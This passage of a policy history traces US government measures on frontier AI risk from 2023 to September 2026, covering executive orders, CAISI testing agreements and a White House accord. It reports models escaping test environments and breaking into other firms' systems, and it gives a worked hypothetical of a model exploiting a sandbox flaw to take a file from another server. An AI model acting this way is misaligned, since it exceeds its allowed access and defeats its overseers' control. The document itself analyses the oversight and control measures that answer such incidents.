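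The memorandum requires much more work on some dangers than on others, though it doesn't formally rank them. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of cyber abilities. The Department of Energy had the same time to seek a way of testing for nuclear and radiological risks, and then had to evaluate a frontier model. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. No agency had to develop classified tests of autonomy. The institute also had to issue guidance for developers. The topics listed for that guidance include measuring weapons and cyber abilities and dealing with models that impersonate people, but not measuring whether a model can escape control.

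Testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear bomb requires secret knowledge that only a few agencies have, while researchers can study autonomy with unclassified methods. This difference explains the lack of classified tests for autonomy, but it doesn't explain the gap in the guidance. Overall, loss of control seems to have been the third priority, after weapons and cyberattacks.

All these testing deadlines fell after Biden left office. The earliest was 21 February 2025, a month into the next administration.

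The memorandum's drafters treated safety and speed as parts of the same effort and did not settle which should take priority. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) reproduces a passage warning that the country "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" unless the government acts with "responsible speed" both to use AI and to keep it safe. If the institute found that a model could seriously harm public safety, it was to inform the developer and recommend remedies, but the developer could still release the model.

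### The Gladstone study

The government also paid for a study that proposed going much further. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run a four-person company called Gladstone AI, had been briefing officials on AI risk since 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many officials agreed that the risks were significant but told the brothers that another team was responsible. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with weapons of mass destruction, eventually commissioned a report from them for $250,000 to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors.

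Gladstone delivered its 247-page report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), in February 2024. The report describes conversations over thirteen months with more than 200 people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of large cloud companies and AI safety organisations, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI companies. It identifies weaponisation and loss of control as the main dangers, and defines the latter as a system becoming so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". It notes that leading companies expected that, by the end of the decade or earlier, they would build AI that outperforms people in every economically and strategically relevant field.

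They propose starting with steps the president could take within one to three years: an observatory to follow the technology, interim safeguards for developers, a task force to oversee them, and tighter export controls. Congress would then create a regulator with the power to license advanced AI, and set civil and criminal liability for harm. Finally, the United States would seek a treaty and an international agency to check compliance. They also recommend federal funding for research on keeping very capable AI under control.

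The most controversial proposal was to make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The regulator might set the limit just above the amount used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, and raise it once there was good evidence of safety. Companies would need permission even for some smaller models. Harris and colleagues also wanted the government to consider making it illegal to publish the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences. Biden's order had only required companies that crossed a threshold to file a report.

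None of this was government policy. The first page states that the views are not those of the State Department or the government. A State Department official repeated the point to CNN, according to Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, and the White House responded by praising its own executive order. The department's decision to commission the study for $250,000 shows that some officials thought the question worth studying, but not that they agreed with the conclusions.

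Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the training ban without an outside shock. He also asked whether a ban on publishing weights would just send open-source developers to Europe. That seems a serious problem for any national ban, and the proposed treaty addresses it only if other countries sign.

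Other critics attacked the study's methods and its authors. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* included the heads of two AI companies among the sceptics. One endorsed a post that apparently complained of an unscientific survey, and the other called the supposed threat from open-source AI "very silly". VentureBeat also found it strange that Mark Beall, the third author, launched a political fundraising group for AI safety on the day the report came out. Jeremie Harris replied that the group was independent of Gladstone, and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding.

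The complaint about the survey is fair for at least one result. Gladstone asked experts at leading companies for the chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone admitted that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, which makes 20% look somewhat too high but is little evidence against 4%. The proposals don't depend on these estimates, though, and Gladstone also concedes that regulation could prove harmful if AI develops more slowly than it expects.

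Specialists' reactions were more mixed than the headlines. The computer scientist David Bader saw "a lot of hype" but also many real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). Joel Meyer, who had led the creation of Homeland Security's first AI task force before joining a software company, called talk of extinction "quite alarmist" in Nextgov's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study* (2024). He opposed onerous limits on frontier AI because he thought they would put the country at a disadvantage. But when asked how AI could destroy humanity, he named people losing control of advanced systems as one danger, and he wanted testing to begin during development. The Biden administration took roughly the same position, which was to prepare for the danger without slowing AI development.

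### Did the order serve speculative fears or large companies?

One objection to Order 14110 is that people with eccentric fears about the future had captured it. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (2024) argues that RAND heavily shaped the order and had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and in which many people worry about AI. The article cites $25 million that RAND received from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It also criticises the expected appointment of the researcher Paul Christiano to the AI Safety Institute, saying that he sees about a 50% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

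These connections are a reason to read the order carefully, but they don't show that any clause in it is wrong. They also don't reliably predict what RAND's researchers conclude. A year later, those researchers found no good evidence for an AI takeover within 30 years.

The order's principles include protecting workers and preventing discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, which are present-day concerns. The order mentions loss of control in one of three examples in a definition, and self-replication as one item in a list of tests. The reporting duties did apply to frontier models and not to biased hiring software, as the critics could point out. But most of what companies had to report concerned theft, weapons and cyberattacks, which are dangers even without superintelligence.

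Only a developer with access to an enormous computing cluster could cross the order's interim reporting threshold, so a start-up with a modest model would have had nothing to report. This is the best reply to the suspicion that large companies welcome regulation because it burdens their smaller rivals more, which arose partly because the heads of several had visited the White House and signed the extinction statement. The order also told the government to address the risk of dominant firms using chips, computing power, cloud storage and data to disadvantage competitors.

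That reply would have weakened if Commerce had left the threshold unchanged, because computing gets cheaper and smaller firms would eventually have crossed it. The suspicion isn't very convincing as an objection to a duty to file reports. It would be much more reasonable as an objection to Gladstone's licensing scheme, since a company that already has a licence benefits when others find one hard to get.

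### What ended in January 2025

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Commerce was no longer instructed to demand reports on frontier models, and its unfinished rule lost the order it was meant to carry out. The order's definition that included evading human control ceased to bind anyone. The Defense Production Act was still law, so a later president could try the same approach again.

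Other measures did not end automatically. In another order that month, Trump told senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). That review would have included the security memorandum, which Biden had issued to carry out one of his order's instructions. The AI Safety Institute continued as CAISI. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been renegotiated and were still in force in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The voluntary agreements outlasted the compulsory reports partly because both companies were willing to continue and partly because the reports had depended on one president's order.

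### The five questions

Biden's officials went further than their predecessors on the fourth question by requiring something of AI companies for the first time. They did not forecast when people might lose control of AI, but they acted as if the government needed information about it immediately. On the fifth question they went no further than the White House did in 2016, since none of these measures could delay a release.

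| | Voluntary commitments, 2023 | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Security memorandum, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Danger named** | Mainly biosecurity, cybersecurity and harm to society | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, among many present harms | Cyberattacks and weapons first; also autonomous malicious behaviour |
| **When** | No date; testing to begin at once | No date; first reporting duties within 90 days | "Current and near-future" systems |
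| **Who is responsible** | The companies themselves | The Secretary of Commerce | The AI Safety Institute; other agencies for classified weapons and cyber tests |
| **What is compulsory** | Nothing | Reports on training, weights, test results and computing clusters | Tasks for agencies; nothing for companies |
| **What yields** | Not addressed | No power to delay a release | Not settled; developers could release a model despite a warning |

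## The Trump administration, 2025 to August 2026: from removing rules to testing models

President Trump's officials spent much of 2025 removing Biden's rules for AI developers, and in 2026 they built their own testing scheme. Companies join it voluntarily, and its designers focused on one danger, AI that is very good at hacking. Several of the administration's documents mention loss of control, but mostly as an obstacle to using AI in the armed forces, and none of the main documents discusses extinction.

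### Removing the rules

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Order 14110, Trump signed its replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

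The order also required advisers to review what agencies had done under Biden and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures where the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. The order did not require anyone to consider what a measure was preventing, so a reporting rule that took companies a few hours a month and revealed a dangerous model could have counted as an obstacle just as easily as a pointless one.

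In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, but would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American AI, a role somewhat at odds with testing the same companies' products.

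The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that testers can show fairly quickly, such as a model's ability to find flaws in software, over those that nobody can show today, such as a model in 2030 resisting being switched off. It doesn't exclude loss of control, since researchers have demonstrated early signs of it in the laboratory and Lutnick's three risks are only examples. But Biden's security memorandum had included autonomous malicious behaviour among the things the institute should test for, and Lutnick left it out. His statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI systems, where the fear is presumably that a rival government planted it.

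CAISI kept testing models after it was renamed, although Axios had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. It also published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The administration published its action plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The introduction, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, compares it with the space race, and promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. In *Noteworthy*, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, annotate the plan. One of them, Vivek Chilukuri, agreed that the country should extend its lead but thought that talk of dominance would worry the allies that the administration wants to build on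 American technology.

The race matters for the fifth question because, if the main danger is that China wins it, any delay is dangerous and every week of safety testing has to be justified. The plan therefore begins by recommending that federal agencies find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and that they consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send AI-related funding.

The introduction also commits the government to monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and the body of the plan has more about controlling AI than its title suggests. One section, in the text that AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, admits that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that their developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends research on three subjects:

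- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model;
- control, which means keeping a system within set limits;
- robustness, which means resisting inputs that someone has designed to mislead the system.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds ambitious military technology, was to lead a programme on all three with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

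The plan's reason for this research is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and in other work where lives are at stake. Many people who worry about superintelligence would fund the same research, because a method for detecting that a model is deceiving its operators would help with the second step of the argument for existential risk. But they would set a different standard for how much research is enough. They need methods that keep working once a system is more capable than the people checking it, while an army needs a system reliable enough to use this year. The plan also doesn't suggest slowing down if the research falls behind.

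The section on testing frontier models has a similar emphasis. It warns of new national security risks "in the near future" from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and it makes CAISI responsible for testing American models in partnership with their developers. Part of the reasoning is that American models are ahead, so foreign adversaries will soon have models with the same dangerous capabilities. Testing an American model would therefore also help officials anticipate the threats a later Chinese model might pose.

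Another section of the plan deals with AI failures that disrupt critical services. It recommends standards and portable equipment for emergency teams, and changes to the government's instructions for cyber incidents. Only nine months earlier, RAND had written "not applicable" under recovery from an AI catastrophe. The section is meant for breakdowns and attacks, but a team that can quickly isolate a failing AI system would also be useful if the system were resisting its operators.

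The plan recommends compulsion against one catastrophic risk. Laboratories that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers who screen their orders and customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on voluntary assurances. Such distrust of voluntary assurances about dangerous technology seems sensible, but officials did not extend it to the companies that build frontier models.

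*National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, asks whether all this amounted to AI safety under another name. It notes that the plan never uses the phrase "AI safety" and that Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to discuss it. The suggestion is largely right about weapons and cyberattacks, where the new officials wanted much the same tests as the old ones. It is less convincing about loss of control, which had gone from a weak third priority for testing to a research topic.

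### What the National Security Strategy leaves out

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), dated November, mentions AI five times in 29 pages and never describes it as a danger in itself. It calls for American AI standards to "drive the world forward" and for more energy production, partly to keep the country's lead in AI. It also describes AI as one of the fields that will decide the future of military power, a technology that has won over the Gulf states, and an industry in which the Middle East might attract investment. The words "existential threat" appear once, in a statement that many Europeans regard Russia as one.

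Omissions are usually weak evidence, because no document can cover everything. This one is somewhat stronger evidence than most, because the strategy explains that it leaves things out on purpose. It criticises earlier strategies as laundry lists and states that to prioritise "is to choose". However, the strategy covers foreign policy, and within seven months of its release the same White House had issued two directives on the security of AI. The strategy shows that uncontrolled AI was not among the president's leading foreign policy concerns in late 2025, but it is a poor guide to what his agencies would do about AI at home.

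### Claude Mythos and the agreements of May 2026

Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, seems to have influenced the administration more than any argument about superintelligence had. It was very good at finding software flaws that let attackers in, and Anthropic was still keeping it private at the beginning of June 2026. CIO Dive reported that policymakers, security experts and critical infrastructure operators were worried about the chaos such tools could cause in the wrong hands.

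When a model has this kind of ability, who gets access first matters a great deal. A company that makes hospital software can use early access to repair flaws before criminals use the model to find them and break in. Officials also had their own networks to protect. This helps explain why they responded by seeking early access to models, although early access does little about most other dangers from AI.

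On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with its renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, these gave it access to models from five leading American developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes tests before and after release, some in classified facilities, with experts from across the government taking part. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Otherwise testers might learn only that a model refuses to help with an attack, not what it could do for someone who got round the refusal.

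Axios called the agreements a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. The tone had changed sharply, but the Action Plan had recommended such testing ten months earlier, and CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Reports the day before the announcement said the White House was considering whether to require clearance for new models, which would be a bigger change. CAISI itself was unsettled, as its director, Chris Fall, had only recently replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom officials reportedly pushed out after four days.

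### Executive Order 14409

The White House planned to sign an order on frontier models in late May and had invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump abruptly postponed the signing, which CIO Dive attributed to objections from the industry. On 2 June, he signed a very similar order.

According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft order would have had developers give the government up to 90 days with a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30. The only other notable change BGR found was the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the officials consulted. Officials gave up two-thirds of the time they had wanted, even though companies would not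 have been required to give them access.

Most of the order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computers. Agencies had 30 days to better defend military and civilian networks, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing fixes. The Attorney General was to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

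The provisions on frontier models come in the third section, with a deadline of 60 days. They would work roughly as follows:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks, which are standard tests, of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They also decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building reaches that level. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials.
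3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure before wider release.

A developer can decline at every step. The 30 days are a maximum, although some news reports described them as a minimum, and they precede the model's release to partners, not its public release. The order does not specify what to do if government testers find something alarming. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model.

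Testing models directly for dangerous abilities avoids the main weakness of the computing threshold in Biden's order, but Order 14409 tests only for hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen, or copy itself to avoid being switched off, would fall outside Trump's definition if it was mediocre at hacking. Trump's definition also has no equivalent of the clause in Biden's about evading human control.

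Trump's order improves on Biden's in one respect, because it lets officials examine a model themselves. Under Biden's order, they would mostly have read companies' reports on their own tests. Whether this access is more useful than a legal duty to report depends almost entirely on how many companies agree to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warns of gaps if major developers decline, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse, and that a government store of sensitive details about frontier models could attract attackers.

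The same briefing describes an apparent shift from AI safety, which includes making a system act on human values, to AI security, which includes protecting the system from outside attack. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), supports that reading. It justifies the order by the need to protect American systems and inventions from adversaries, and contrasts Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the scheme as a way for the government to get an "early look" at powerful models.

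### The restriction on Anthropic's models

In the same month the government acted much more forcefully by placing export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

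This need not legally contradict the order's disclaimer of any mandatory clearance, because the disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorises and does not affect the government's other powers. But it makes the scheme look less voluntary, since a company that has seen the government withdraw a competitor's product has a good reason to show officials its next model early, even if the order lets it refuse. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber.

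In this case, the government kept a frontier model from its customers, which none of the measures from 2016 to 2024 could have done. The decision did some harm to a leading American company during what the administration calls a race. It is the best evidence in this period that officials would put safety ahead of speed. But they improvised, using export law against one company, and their concern was the model's ability to hack.

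### Control as a military requirement

On 5 June, Trump signed a second directive, on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also requires every system these agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability is "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does "and take corrective action as needed".

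The second definition is close to the opposite of loss of control, and it is the nearest thing to a federal rule against loss of control in this period. To enforce the memorandum's policies, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate them, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Agencies must also prioritize research on making AI steerable and controllable, if funding is available.

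But the requirement covers only what national security agencies use, so a company could still train an uncontrollable model and sell it to everyone else. The memorandum puts at least as much emphasis on a different kind of control. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or substantially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reasons to prevent a supplier from switching off its equipment in wartime. But in an emergency, the developer may be the first to notice that a model is misbehaving, and under this rule its engineers would need approval before they stepped in.

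Trump's memorandum also cancelled Biden's security memorandum of October 2024, including its instruction to test for autonomous malicious behaviour. The Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) and the Director of National Intelligence now have until early October 2026 to produce standard methods of testing AI for national security use. Those methods might include tests for autonomy, but the memorandum does not require them.

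The White House came closer to the subject of superintelligence in August. Its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) says that approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats", though it describes the timing and the consequences for national security as uncertain. Under AI, it lists "interpretability and control" among twelve subjects critical to national security. The strategy says the country must prepare for threats from technologies still in their infancy, but that this "cannot mean halting technological progress". It proposes that the United States lead instead, so that no breakthrough takes the country by surprise.

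Leading in AI is a reasonable answer to a surprise from China, but a much worse one if the danger comes from the system itself, since whoever builds such a system first is also the first to face it. The strategy leaves room for another approach by recommending "cooperative mutual restraint" in some areas. Its examples are the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and they do not include AI. It also calls for assessments of where else restraint would serve American interests.

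### The incidents of summer 2026

In July a model that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI confirmed the breach, and lawmakers called for a government-controlled "kill-switch", according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). A few days later Anthropic disclosed three similar intrusions, in which two of its models had escaped their test environments.

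By August 2026 AI systems had acted against their operators' intentions on other organisations' computers. These incidents weaken one reason for doubt, which was that Uuk and colleagues had found no strong grounds for expecting such behaviour outside the laboratory. They were not losses of control in the strict sense that Bengio and colleagues use, because the companies could still stop their models. Nor do they show that any model was trying to gain power. A more ordinary explanation is that the systems ignored a boundary to finish their tasks.

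The incidents also show how much officials depended on the companies for information. Biden's order had required developers above its threshold to report the results of certain safety tests, so the Commerce Department might have learned of an escape during testing. That requirement ended in January 2025.

### The framework that the White House did not publish

On 4 August, three days after the deadline in Order 14409, officials met AI companies to go through the draft framework for examining models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller firms attended. Participation would be voluntary, and the review would reportedly cover only models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, and only the companies that might take part would know the details.

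Forlini could not determine whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside researchers' comments, or something else. There are reasonable arguments for some secrecy. The order requires the benchmarks to be classified. If officials published them, a rival state could learn what American agencies can detect, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Companies will also share more about an unreleased product if they trust the government to keep the information confidential.

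Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Rules that are both secret and voluntary are worse than rules that are only one or the other, because journalists and customers can ask whether a company followed voluntary rules if they are public, and the government can enforce secret rules if they are compulsory. When rules are both, outsiders cannot tell whether a company took part, what its model had to pass, or whether officials raised concerns that the company then ignored. A start-up that was not at the meeting would also have trouble preparing for a review it knew nothing about.

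There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret, but not the rest of the framework. The White House could have published who takes part, how long a review lasts and what happens when a model does badly without revealing the tests. Even OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had said that a national framework should be clear and credible, "with defined criteria, timelines". Secrecy about results was not new, since the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency either. But the White House also kept the procedure secret, whereas Biden's officials had published the reporting duties and most of the testing instructions.

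### Was the return to testing about cyberattacks or loss of control?

The move to testing models was mostly about cyberattacks. The order Trump signed on 2 June sets its threshold by cyber ability and gives the decision to the head of an agency that specialises in codes and hacking. Neither the order nor the fact sheet names Mythos, so the link to that model depends on timing and press reports, but the order fits the problem that Mythos posed very closely. Alarm over the runaway AI agents in the Hugging Face breach cannot have prompted the order or CAISI's new agreements, because the breach happened in July and CAISI signed the agreements in May.

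Fear of loss of control may have added urgency by August. The meeting took place within days of Anthropic's disclosure, and lawmakers were already talking about switching systems off. But the framework's reported scope was still that of the June order, which suggests that the incidents had not changed officials' minds about what to test for. This conclusion is somewhat tentative, because the memorandum of 5 June calls for a classified annex, which could show otherwise.

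The dangers of cyberattack and loss of control also overlap. The Hugging Face breach, for example, was both a cyberattack and a failure of control. An AI system that lacked only access to other computers would need to be good at hacking to escape its operators, so a test that identifies excellent hackers will pick out many of the models most able to escape. To that extent, the government was preparing for loss of control without intending to.

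The overlap has limits, because a benchmark of ability measures what a model can do when asked. Two models with the same score would get the same designation, even if one followed its instructions and the other regularly ignored them. Early access for banks and utilities makes sense as a defense against criminals with a copy of the model, but it also connects the model to critical infrastructure sooner, which is a danger if the model itself is the threat. A government mainly afraid of losing control would test how models behave unsupervised and decide in advance what result should stop a release, but Order 14409 requires neither.

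### The five questions

The administration treated AI-assisted hacking as a present danger and loss of control as a matter for research and military procurement. It clearly put safety before speed only once, when it restricted Anthropic's models, and it did not base that restriction on any of the documents below.

| | Action Plan and CAISI, 2025–26 | Order 14409 and the August framework, 2026 | Memorandum NSPM-11, 2026 |
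| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Danger named** | Losing the race; cyberattacks and weapons; unpredictable AI in defence | Cyberattacks | Falling behind adversaries; dependence on suppliers; AI that agencies cannot monitor or correct |
| **When** | Weapons and cyber risks "in the near future"; no date for loss of control | Now, with deadlines of 30 and 60 days | No date for the danger; most tasks due within 90 or 120 days |
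| **Who is responsible** | CAISI for testing; the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency for research on control | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count; Treasury, War and Homeland Security design the framework | The Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads |
| **What is compulsory** | Nothing for AI developers | Tasks for agencies; nothing for developers | Controllability in systems that national security agencies adopt; repeat offenders can lose contracts |
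| **What yields** | Rules that hinder AI development | Testing time, which fell from 90 days to 30; developers still decide on release | Not settled; agencies must adopt frontier models "without delay" and also assure their safety |

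## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026

In September 2026 President Trump repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, but on the 29th he signed a safety agreement with leaders of six AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers models that break out of their test environments, a problem his June order on frontier models did not address. The companies joined voluntarily, and the government has no role in checking that they comply.

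### Trump's reply to the extinction warnings

The warnings that month came from inside the industry. Two Anthropic researchers said that AI could cause human extinction in the not-too-distant future, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slower race towards superintelligence. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano described a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

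Trump was unmoved by the warnings and prioritized keeping the United States ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026), published on 11 September. Two days later, in Ireland, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026) quotes him describing the end of humanity as one of the "things that won't happen". By the next day he was calling fears of imminent extinction a "hoax" and saying that the only guardrails the country needed were itself and a smart president, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026).

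These remarks go well beyond earlier official doubts. The 2016 White House committee thought general AI was decades away, and RAND's researchers called the likelihood of an AI takeover unknowable, but neither group ruled it out.

Trump's main reason, the race with China, concerns the disadvantages of caution. Even if it is a good reason to be less cautious, it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

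Trump's argument from the race with China is fairly strong against a long pause by one country but rather weak against testing. He put the American lead at roughly one year, according to Mills. A 30-day government review, the longest that the June order allows, would use up about a twelfth of that lead even if the developer did no other work in the meantime. A pause of a year or more could use up all of it unless China paused too, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had ruled out such cooperation.

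### A new name for all AI

On 29 September Trump signed two documents. One was an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

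The order's new name for artificial intelligence, "Super Intelligence", does not set a level of ability that a system must reach to qualify. The order therefore does not recognise superintelligence in the technical sense, which requires such a threshold. The U.S. Code defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set, and a spam filter fits that definition. If agencies apply the new name to everything the old one covered, a spam filter will count as "Super Intelligence" with no change in its abilities.

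The government already uses the name this broadly. Its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* offers "SI literacy" to schoolchildren and applies the new label to orders from 2025 on data centres and technology exports. On the morning of 29 September, Trump launched America.gov, a website that uses AI to direct people to federal services, and by the end of the day it was also labelled "Super Intelligence". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter warns readers about the broad meaning (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

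Trump says AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. But he can believe AI is enormously powerful without believing that anyone might lose control of it, and the new name reflects only the belief in its power.

The change will make official documents harder to interpret. According to the same website, America is "in a race for Super Intelligence" and intends to win. In the technical sense, that would be a plan to build machines far beyond human ability before anyone else does, but in the new official sense it means only that the United States wants to lead in AI, its stated policy since January 2025. A future official warning about "Super Intelligence" might concern only fake videos. Anyone drafting a law against superintelligence in the technical sense will have to define it carefully, or opponents could claim that the law bans spam filters.

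### What the companies agreed to

Trump signed the other document, the accord, with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

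1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. It does this during both training and deployment. It should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** This team confirms that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
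3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** The committee oversees the people running the controls, receives their reports and those of both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as earlier American documents did, but its language on unintended hacking is newer. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments, and the accord addresses that kind of behaviour fairly directly. The June order covers how good a model is at hacking, while the first layer of the accord also covers whether a model hacks when nobody wanted it to.

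Monitoring during training is also an improvement, because a model can escape before it reaches a pre-release test. But the accord has no separate item for models that resist being switched off or copy themselves to avoid deletion. Such behavior would count as an alignment problem, and each company would decide what to look for and how thoroughly.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into laws or regulations might eventually make sense. For now, the accord sets no penalty for breaking it, gives the government no right to review a model, and does not require anyone to publish anything. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

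The accord is more specific than the 2023 voluntary commitments about who inside a company should check whom, and it gives the board a clear job. It is weaker on sharing information with governments, because companies can keep every report it calls for internal.

### A worked example

Suppose one of the signatories is training a model it plans to release in six weeks. During a test of its programming skills, the model cannot find a file it needs. It discovers a flaw in the software that isolates the test, gets onto the internet, and takes the file from another company's server.

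The internal controls come first. Monitoring software detects the strange traffic after nine hours, and engineers cut the connection. They can repair the flaw in an afternoon, and they can also pause the training if their managers agree.

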